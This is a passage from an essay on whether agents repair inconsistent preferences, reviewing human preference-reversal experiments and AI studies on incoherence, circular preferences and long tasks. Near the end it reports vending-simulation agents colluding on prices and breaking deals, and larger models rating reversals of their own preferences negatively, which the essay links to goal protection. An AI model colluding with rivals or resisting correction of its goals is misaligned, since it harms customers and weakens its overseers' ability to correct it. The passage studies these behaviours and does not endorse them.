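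An earlier auction experiment was more encouraging. In Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), people tried to sell the same bet five times in a row. In one version, 29 of 60 choices conflicted with the prices people set in the first round, and 18 conflicted with those they set in the fifth. Braga suggests this was because four of the five people in each auction failed to sell and had to play the bet. They would often have lost on the long shot and learned that they had overpriced it. In the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, nobody played a bet until the end.

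Cox and Grether's participants also moved their asking prices towards earlier market prices. Someone else's price for a bet doesn't show how much you want to play it, so some participants may have become more consistent just by copying market prices.

Experience has a clearer effect on a different inconsistency. People often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Someone might refuse to sell a mug for less than $7 but pay no more than $3 for an identical one. The endowment effect makes people trade too little, so a money pump can't exploit it, but it can make them miss good trades.

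Loomes and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank over their six rounds. By the last round, the gap at the market level was no longer statistically significant, although individuals still asked for more than they offered. In 2003, the economist John List found that the gap among people at a sports card market was smallest for those who had traded most. This comparison alone doesn't prove that trading removed the gap, since people who part with things easily may trade more.

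Experience in a market doesn't remove every inconsistency. A year earlier, List had found that even professional sports card dealers sometimes valued a bundle of cards less when it contained more cards.

### Correction after reflection

A loss can make someone change their answers without understanding what was wrong with them. Other experimenters have explained the inconsistency and left people free to keep it. Many of these experiments use choices that the economist Maurice Allais designed in the 1950s, which resemble the earlier example of the certain million. In one version, people first choose between:

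- $1 million for certain
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This violates the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence requirement, under which preferences shouldn't depend on what two options have in common. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing gives the second choice, so your preference shouldn't change.

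The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the sure-thing principle, once reversed one of his own preferences to comply with it and wrote that he had "corrected an error". The economist Maurice Allais thought reasonable people could violate the principle deliberately.

In 1974 Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people to make Allais's choices, gave them an argument for the answer they had rejected, and asked them again. The most common response was still to violate Savage's independence axiom. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, got the same result with 147 people and real payments.

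#### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people which rules they wanted to follow. The rules were six requirements of consistent choice, including transitivity and independence, explained with coloured circles instead of mathematics. Anyone who endorsed a rule agreed to have it applied to some of their decisions, with real money at stake. For example, if they endorsed transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, their choice between A and C would be set to A.

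The participants then made choices that were likely to break the rules. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each rule they had endorsed alongside the choices that broke it. The participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

People endorsed the rules about 85% of the time. They endorsed senseless versions, such as choosing C over A in the example above, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. But people who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who didn't. So until somebody shows it the conflict, an agent that wants to be coherent may be no more coherent than one that doesn't.

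When participants saw the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and kept both in just over a third. People thus corrected almost half of these inconsistencies after a single prompt, without first suffering a loss, but many were willing to leave an inconsistency they had just seen.

These averages hide large differences between the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time, looking for rules where people were more willing to correct a violation than with the senseless version. Only two passed this test: transitivity, and the rule that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice. Under the second rule, someone who picks chicken over fish and pasta should still pick chicken when the pasta runs out. Independence did not pass, which fits the results with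 Allais's choices.

In a new online experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for the rule about unwanted options, but with smaller effects. They suspect that people don't recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. Another possible explanation is that people disagree with the rules. Someone who understands the sure-thing principle and rejects it isn't slow to repair their preferences, because they don't think there is anything to repair. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also notes that Nielsen and Rehbeck first introduced the rules in the abstract, whereas Humphrey and Kruse confronted people with arguments directly.

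Better reasoners may even be less willing to change inconsistent choices. In a separate online experiment on independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a short test of careful reasoning were more likely to revise their choices to follow the rule. They call this analysis only suggestive, and careful reasoners may have been more likely to have meant their original choices. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that greater ability always leads to faster repair.

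Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) studied choices closer to a long-term plan in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. The revised choices were on average more consistent with almost all the requirements the researchers tested. The investments were hypothetical, so the students could change their plans without giving anything up.

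### Whether people changed their preferences

People can give consistent answers without having consistent preferences, as a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic illustrates. Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times, but valued the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. She talked him through one cycle of the money pump, which left him 149 points worse off. He said he had noticed the loss immediately, laughed, and asked how many times they were going to do this.

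He accepted that his answers were inconsistent. He could have fixed this by lowering his price for the long shot to 399. He said he could do that to "make myself look rational", but he didn't feel the bet was worth so little. He also couldn't honestly say that he would be happier playing the long shot. In Chu and Chu's experiment, he could have said 399 to stop losing money, and he would have counted as having corrected himself even though he still felt the same about both bets.

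Other people may really have corrected something. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman examined 620 reversals by asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money that lay between the prices they had given the two bets. Braga reports that in almost two-thirds of cases, people took the money over the long shot, even though they had priced the long shot above that sum. Only 10% of the cases involved circular choices. Usually the price of the long shot didn't fit people's choices, and people lowered that price in the experiment by Cherry and colleagues.

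But people may lower their prices on more bets than they need to. Loomes and colleagues describe a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren in which people learned about money pumps, sometimes only from hypothetical examples. They became more consistent, but they also tended to lower their prices for other unlikely prizes that weren't involved in a reversal. This looks more like a new distrust of long shots in general than a judgment about what a particular bet is worth.

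Researchers also disagree about whether there was a stable preference to correct. Plott thinks people have consistent preferences and discover them through practice. If so, the participants' preferences were never incoherent, and they only needed to learn how to express them. Slovic thinks people construct many preferences when asked for them, and that a question about price draws their attention to the prize. On that view, the student would have to change how he arrived at prices, because if he only changed a stored number, he would produce the high price again the next time someone asked.

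### What human incoherence shows about other agents

Grace suggests that coherence pressure may be weak, since people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She gives Allais's choices as an example. But Chu and Chu's participants needed fewer than two losses on average to correct a preference reversal, so an inability to change can't entirely explain why people are still incoherent.

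People may leave their choices inconsistent partly because they have little to gain by correcting them. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated that inconsistent decisions in one preference-reversal experiment cost participants an average of 0.64 cents per decision. Braga thinks the true figure could be much higher, but also suspects that participants didn't notice the loss. Shoppers also seem to lose little through inconsistency. Grace adds that some apparent incoherence may have been useful, because hypocrisy can benefit social animals.

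People also can't inherit what their parents learned about valuing long shots sensibly; parents can give advice, but each child still has to learn to follow it. Our species' few hundred thousand years are therefore more like ten thousand short attempts at repair than one long one, which makes them a poor estimate of how long repair takes an agent that can keep its corrections. They are better evidence that agents can stay incoherent indefinitely when their losses are small and nobody points them out.

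Grace cautions that how hard it is to reform depends on the tools an agent has for it, and the student had poor ones. He knew which number to change and could say the new one, but he couldn't make himself feel that it was right. A program that stored its prices in a list could replace 550 with 399 at once. It could also give the correction to every copy of itself, whereas Chu and Chu's participants each had to lose their own money. Such a program would probably repair itself far faster than people do. An agent whose prices are spread across a neural network may be closer to the student's position.

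Being able to edit itself wouldn't give the agent a reason to choose 399. The student thought that price was wrong, and an agent with the same preferences could raise the same objection. The people who kept Allais's choices after reading the case against them were able to change their answers. We can therefore learn more from human experiments about whether an agent will want to change than about how quickly it can, although an AI system's motives may also differ from ours.

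The measured human repair times are also too short in one respect, because in almost all these experiments the experimenters had already found the inconsistency. They picked bets that they knew would produce inconsistent choices, then either took the participants' money within minutes or put the conflicting answers side by side. Chu and Chu's figure of 1.7 rounds leaves out the time people would have needed to find the inconsistency on their own, and an agent with billions of options might spend most of its repair time on that search.

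## What AI systems show about noticing and correcting inconsistency

An AI system can correct an inconsistency only for the duration of a task, it can change itself so that the correction lasts, or its developers can retrain it. Omohundro's argument is about lasting changes that a system makes to itself. Most of the available evidence is about the other two kinds of correction, or only measures how consistent AI systems are at one time.

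### The hot mess conjecture

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is very demanding, and he expected it to become harder as a system grew more complex.

He tested the idea with a small survey of people he knew. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

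The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question described it in several ways, including both how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function and how free the entity is of self-undermining behaviour. A thermostat fits a single goal well because it does so little, while a large company may fit one badly because it has many aims, even if they don't undermine one another. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that we may understand less of what intelligent animals do, so a crow could seem less coherent than a sea anemone even if it isn't.

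Even if the conjecture is true, incoherence may not make intelligent agents ineffective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 90% coherently has 9 effective units, while one with 100 units that applies half coherently has 50. He also acknowledged that sufficiently intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. His survey couldn't test this because it compared different entities rather than following any over time.

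### Splitting errors into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with measurements of AI models' errors. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. Variance is the part of the error that changes from one attempt to the next, and bias is the systematic part.

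Suppose a model writes the same program 30 times, and a test checks each version.

| Versions that fail | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

With a single test, incoherence equals the share of attempts that succeed, so a model becomes more "incoherent" as it improves. With several tests, incoherence also depends on how the failures are spread across them. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the rest scores 0, while a model that passes each test half the time scores 0.5, although both have the same average result.

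Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all released by the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would respond to events such as being disconnected.

The models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because those questions were harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same science question or software repair. Attempts longer than the median were about as successful as shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

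Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, and on easy general-knowledge questions their remaining errors were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise with size, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

Averaging several answers to a question made errors less incoherent, because it reduced variance without affecting bias. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. But an agent acting in the world often can't use averaging, since it can't, for example, place 32 different orders with a supplier and receive the average.

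#### A model that imitates an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. The models had from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

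This case is small and artificial, but it at least involves pursuing a goal. The variance came from starting the models at 4,096 different points, not from random choices, since each model always produced its most probable output. A model could therefore do the same thing every time it started from a given point and still count as incoherent.

### Why erratic errors are not conflicting aims

Hägele and colleagues call their measure "error-incoherence", and it can give the opposite result from a test of conflicting aims. The pizza agent always makes the same three swaps. If the right behaviour is to keep its money, all of its error is bias and it scores 0. An agent that has one settled aim and fails a single test once in a thousand attempts scores 0.999, although it almost always achieves that aim.

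The measure also leaves out how much an agent loses. If an agent's total error falls from 20% to 2% while its incoherence rises from 0.3 to 0.8, its variance falls from 6% to 1.6% and its systematic error falls from 14% to 0.4%. The agent has become more reliable in every way that affects its resources, so it has more time to repair itself before its losses stop it.

Several different failures can produce erratic errors. An agent might break a safety rule because it read the rule thousands of words earlier and has lost track of it. A reminder just before it acts would probably fix this. Another agent might break the rule because it never checked whether the rule applied, so it needs to learn to check. A third might break the rule despite remembering it and knowing it applies, because of a conflicting aim. Only the third might need to repair its preferences. Experimenters could separate these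 failures by adding a reminder, then a prompt to check, and seeing which errors remained.

The finding about long reasoning is still relevant to self-defeat because an ambitious agent has to carry out long plans, and small random errors can accumulate if it doesn't correct them. But the comparison between long and short attempts doesn't show that reasoning for longer causes erratic errors. A model may reason for longer on some attempts because it is already confused.

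One example comes closer to measuring preferences. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The switching suggests that the model had no stable preference on this question, but it doesn't show whether the model had two conflicting preferences or none.

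### Whether models' preferences fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preferences more directly by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. More capable models had fewer circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). In the largest models, less than 1% of the triples they sampled were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

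This is a large improvement, but 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million triples. If 1% of a model's triples were circular, about 207,000 of them would be, and someone picking triples at random would find one after about 100 tries on average.

More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

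Consistency over time did not improve in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and various amounts up to five years later. As models grew larger, their answers fitted hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent also discounts hyperbolically. On Monday it wants to wait for $30, but on Tuesday it takes $16. So models may get better at ranking outcomes at one moment but remain likely to change their plans later. The questions always compared money now with money later, so they don't show whether a model would reverse its choice as the later date approached.

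#### When the order of the options matters

Some models' answers depend on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of options in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent. Some readers objected that this habit could overwhelm any real preference. Mazeika and colleagues replied that choosing by position is how some models express indifference.

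*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should give each label half of the choice probability. The difference matters for money pumps because a seller doesn't have to ask in both orders. If a model always picks the first option when indifferent, the seller can always list a one-cent swap first.

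#### Several consistent rankings in one model

Combining many answers can also hide disagreement within a model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and how long radioactive isotopes last. They asked about every pair of items many times, with different wordings and in both orders.

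Chawla and colleagues tested whether the inconsistencies were random errors around a single ranking. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and makes independent random errors, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models violated this requirement too often for chance to explain, even with the wording and order fixed. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

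This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that circular preferences become rare. A model that chose A over C only 60% of the time would fail the stricter test without having any. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters.

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Google's Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with about 2.6 for human answers. Their method is less reliable with five rankings, so the DeepSeek figure is uncertain. For jokes, Gemma 4 31B's effective number was about three, so a model can be consistent about one subject but not another.

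Whether such a model would lose money depends on how often it switches between rankings. Suppose it has the three repairs of the pizza agent's preferences and picks one at random for each decision. Two of the three rankings favour each swap, so it accepts each swap with a probability of two-thirds and accepts all three, completing the money pump, about 30% of the time. If it picks one ranking at the start of a conversation and keeps it, it will always refuse one of the swaps.

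If this description is right, the model would have to settle on one ranking or find a stable way to combine several to repair itself, much like the company whose departments want different things. Correcting a few wrong entries in a list wouldn't be enough. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the model's choices look as if it contains separate rankings, not that it literally does.

#### Consistent choices and inconsistent prices

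A model can rank options consistently and still put inconsistent prices on them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate how much a person with certain preferences would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to like it as much as another. The two sets of answers often didn't fit any single set of dollar values. Averaging more answers reduces random variation but doesn't remove this kind of conflict.

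Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for a direct flight and $300 for one with a stop, but when asked to compare the two, it estimates a difference of only $40. An agent that used the first estimates to buy upgrades and the second to sell them could pay $100 to upgrade to the direct flight, then switch back for $40, losing $60. A test for circular preferences wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent would prefer the direct flight throughout.

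These models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the results don't show that the models had conflicting aims of their own. But an assistant that shops for people could still waste their money this way.

#### Whether stated preferences affect what models do

An agent needs a reason to repair its preferences, and the preferences that models report may not provide one. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted an average of 94% of further choices.

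They then gave the models writing and translation tasks in a supposed competition. They told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. Other AI models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome.

| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | Share of comparisons won by the version named first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model liked against one it disliked | 51% |
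| A strong request for effort against no such request | 77% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 41% |

The models could evidently produce better or worse work, but promising them outcomes they said they liked did not reliably affect its quality. A model that doesn't write a better essay to get an outcome it prefers may also not reform its preferences to avoid losing one. This is only indirect evidence, because the models may not have believed the promises, and writing an essay is different from changing oneself.

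### Finding and fixing contradictions

To find an inconsistency, an agent has to compare its answers. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each answer independently, as did Ford and colleagues, so the models never saw the answers that conflicted. This is a fair way to measure consistency, but we learn little from it about what a model would do if someone showed it the inconsistency, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people.

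Showing models their earlier answers can make them more consistent without making them more accurate. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to stick with an initial choice they could see, even when advised against it. The effect disappeared when the initial answer came from another model. The study attributes the effect to a drive for self-consistency that can keep a model from responding properly to new information.

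Such a drive could help or harm an agent with circular preferences. It might stop the agent from trading back to a pizza it had already given up, as Thornley's rule would. It might also make the agent defend each of its three preferences when someone pointed out the circle.

Methods for correcting a model from outside can also remove contradictions without making its answers true. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) presents such methods for simple questions but finds no effective way to make the answers both consistent and true. If a model says that Ann is older than Bob, Bob is older than Carol, and Carol is older than Ann, reversing any one answer removes the contradiction. Choosing the right one requires knowing something about their ages, and with preferences there may be no such fact to check.

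Hägele and colleagues counted how often "Wait" appeared in models' reasoning, as a sign that the models were catching their own mistakes. On science questions, the count had no clear relationship with how incoherent the models' errors were. On general-knowledge questions, errors were more incoherent when the word appeared more often. The word is a crude sign of self-correction, and a model may use it more when it is already struggling with a question. Hägele and colleagues also cite a finding by Feng and colleagues that removing failed lines of reasoning improved accuracy, and took it to mean that models' natural error correction was very ineffective at the time.

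### Recovering during a long task

A mistake can make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched common words with numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in the initial test, Qwen3 32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

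If every step has the same chance p of success and any error is fatal, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is approximately

ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance (s = 50%) of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. The formula behind these numbers assumes that errors don't affect one another, but Sinha and colleagues found that they do.

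In one experiment, researchers edited the record of a model's previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Larger models stayed more accurate after a long history without errors, but past mistakes still affected them. In the race model, this would mean that an agent's loss rate rises as it makes mistakes, leaving it less time to repair itself than a constant rate would suggest.

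The accuracy of Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed about the same even when all their previous answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. This suggests that the models avoided the influence of past mistakes by starting afresh rather than by finding and correcting them.

Removing old answers from the record also helped models that didn't reason first, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing old answers works well for a running total, which the model can recalculate. It could harm an agent that relies on a patch for incomplete preferences, because the agent has to remember which options it has turned down. An agent on a long task needs to keep the record of its commitments without copying the mistakes in it.

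Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps models could complete in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one fatal error every 9,750 steps. Both models are now old, so these figures are better evidence of how much reasoning helps than of what current models can do.

#### Running a business for a year

A simulated business gives an agent more ways to go wrong and more time to recover. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by the company Andon Labs, in which an AI agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent has to order stock, set prices, pay daily fees and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. The main score is an average over five runs.

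Early attempts to let AI run real shops went badly. Futurism described an AI-run kiosk in a newspaper's offices that started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Later models did much better in simulation. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, at $11,182.

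The three models could email one another and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Its words and actions conflicted, but its preferences may not have, since a coherent competitor might persuade its rivals to keep their prices high so that it could undercut them.

A final balance also doesn't show how well an agent recovers from mistakes. An agent that wastes $2,000 in March, notices in April and earns the money back by the summer could finish with the same amount as one that makes no serious mistakes but earns less each month. To estimate repair time, you would need to know when each agent first went wrong, when it noticed and whether it made the same mistake again.

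### What current ability implies

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than the models in most of these experiments could. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR measured the length of software tasks that leading models could complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. As Sinha and colleagues note, METR found that this length was doubling about every seven months.

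Models could hardly have made this progress if their errors always accumulated as Sinha and colleagues found in models that don't reason first. They must be making fewer serious mistakes, correcting more of those they make, or both. METR's figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and an agent that succeeds half the time may still fail badly the other half. But the figure does make it unlikely that ordinary inconsistency will limit AI systems to short tasks.

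A high score on single attempts doesn't guarantee reliability. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of questions correctly on one try. If its mistakes fall at random, it will answer only about 86% of the questions correctly five times in a row. If it always fails the same 3%, it will answer the rest correctly every time, but trying again won't fix the failures. Either kind of mistake may come from misreading the question rather than from a conflict between aims.

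### Correction by developers

Developers have a strong reason to make their products reliable. Customers notice when a coding assistant undoes its own work or a shopping assistant wastes their money, and they can switch to a competitor. Developers can then retrain the model, change its instructions or give it better tools. This is the route to coherence that Grace attributes to an agent's makers, and it doesn't require the agent to notice its own inconsistency.

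In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI run a real shop. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the shop was unprofitable in its first phase because its mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded. It did better in the second phase, after the developers introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. They made these changes together, so it is unclear how much each helped. The original agent did not repair itself, and a different model partly took over its job.

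Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may make it less likely to continue a pattern of errors in its earlier answers. If so, developers can fix an inconsistency without first identifying it, by rewarding good results.

Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers can see. Circular preferences about which stranger to sacrifice in an imaginary car accident probably won't hurt a model's sales. Rare conflicts could also survive if they don't affect the tasks developers use for training and testing. Commercial pressure is therefore good evidence that AI systems will become better at long, profitable tasks, but weaker evidence that their preferences will become consistent everywhere.

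Developers may also replace a model's preferences when they correct it. Mazeika and colleagues used US census data to simulate a citizens' assembly, then trained a model to make choices more like the assembly's. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it wasn't trained on. The change was an improvement from the developers' point of view, but it would have stopped an agent that was pursuing its original political aims.

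Larger models may be less likely to accept changes to their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more likely to rate a reversal negatively if the original preference was strong. The models did not resist retraining, and the reversals weren't intended to remove inconsistencies. But the result fits Omohundro's expectation that capable systems will try to protect their present goals.

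### Changes that last

None of these results shows a model finding a conflict in its own preferences and permanently removing it. Hägele and colleagues analysed models with fixed weights, and the corrections Sinha and colleagues studied took place within a single task. The improvements in Project Vend came from its developers.

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can make some corrections last without changing its parameters. For example, it could write down that it should never sell below cost, and follow that rule the next day. This would only be a patch, since the agent might still tend to give discounts that break the rule whenever customers asked. It would also stop working if the agent lost the note or failed to read it.

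A direct test of self-repair would begin with an agent that has a known conflict in its preferences and can change them. The experimenters would let it work without mentioning the conflict, and record what it lost before it noticed. If it changed its preferences, they would return weeks later, remove its notes, and offer new trades that exposed the same conflict in a different form. They would also check whether it still pursued its original large aims, because an agent could pass the consistency test by abandoning them.
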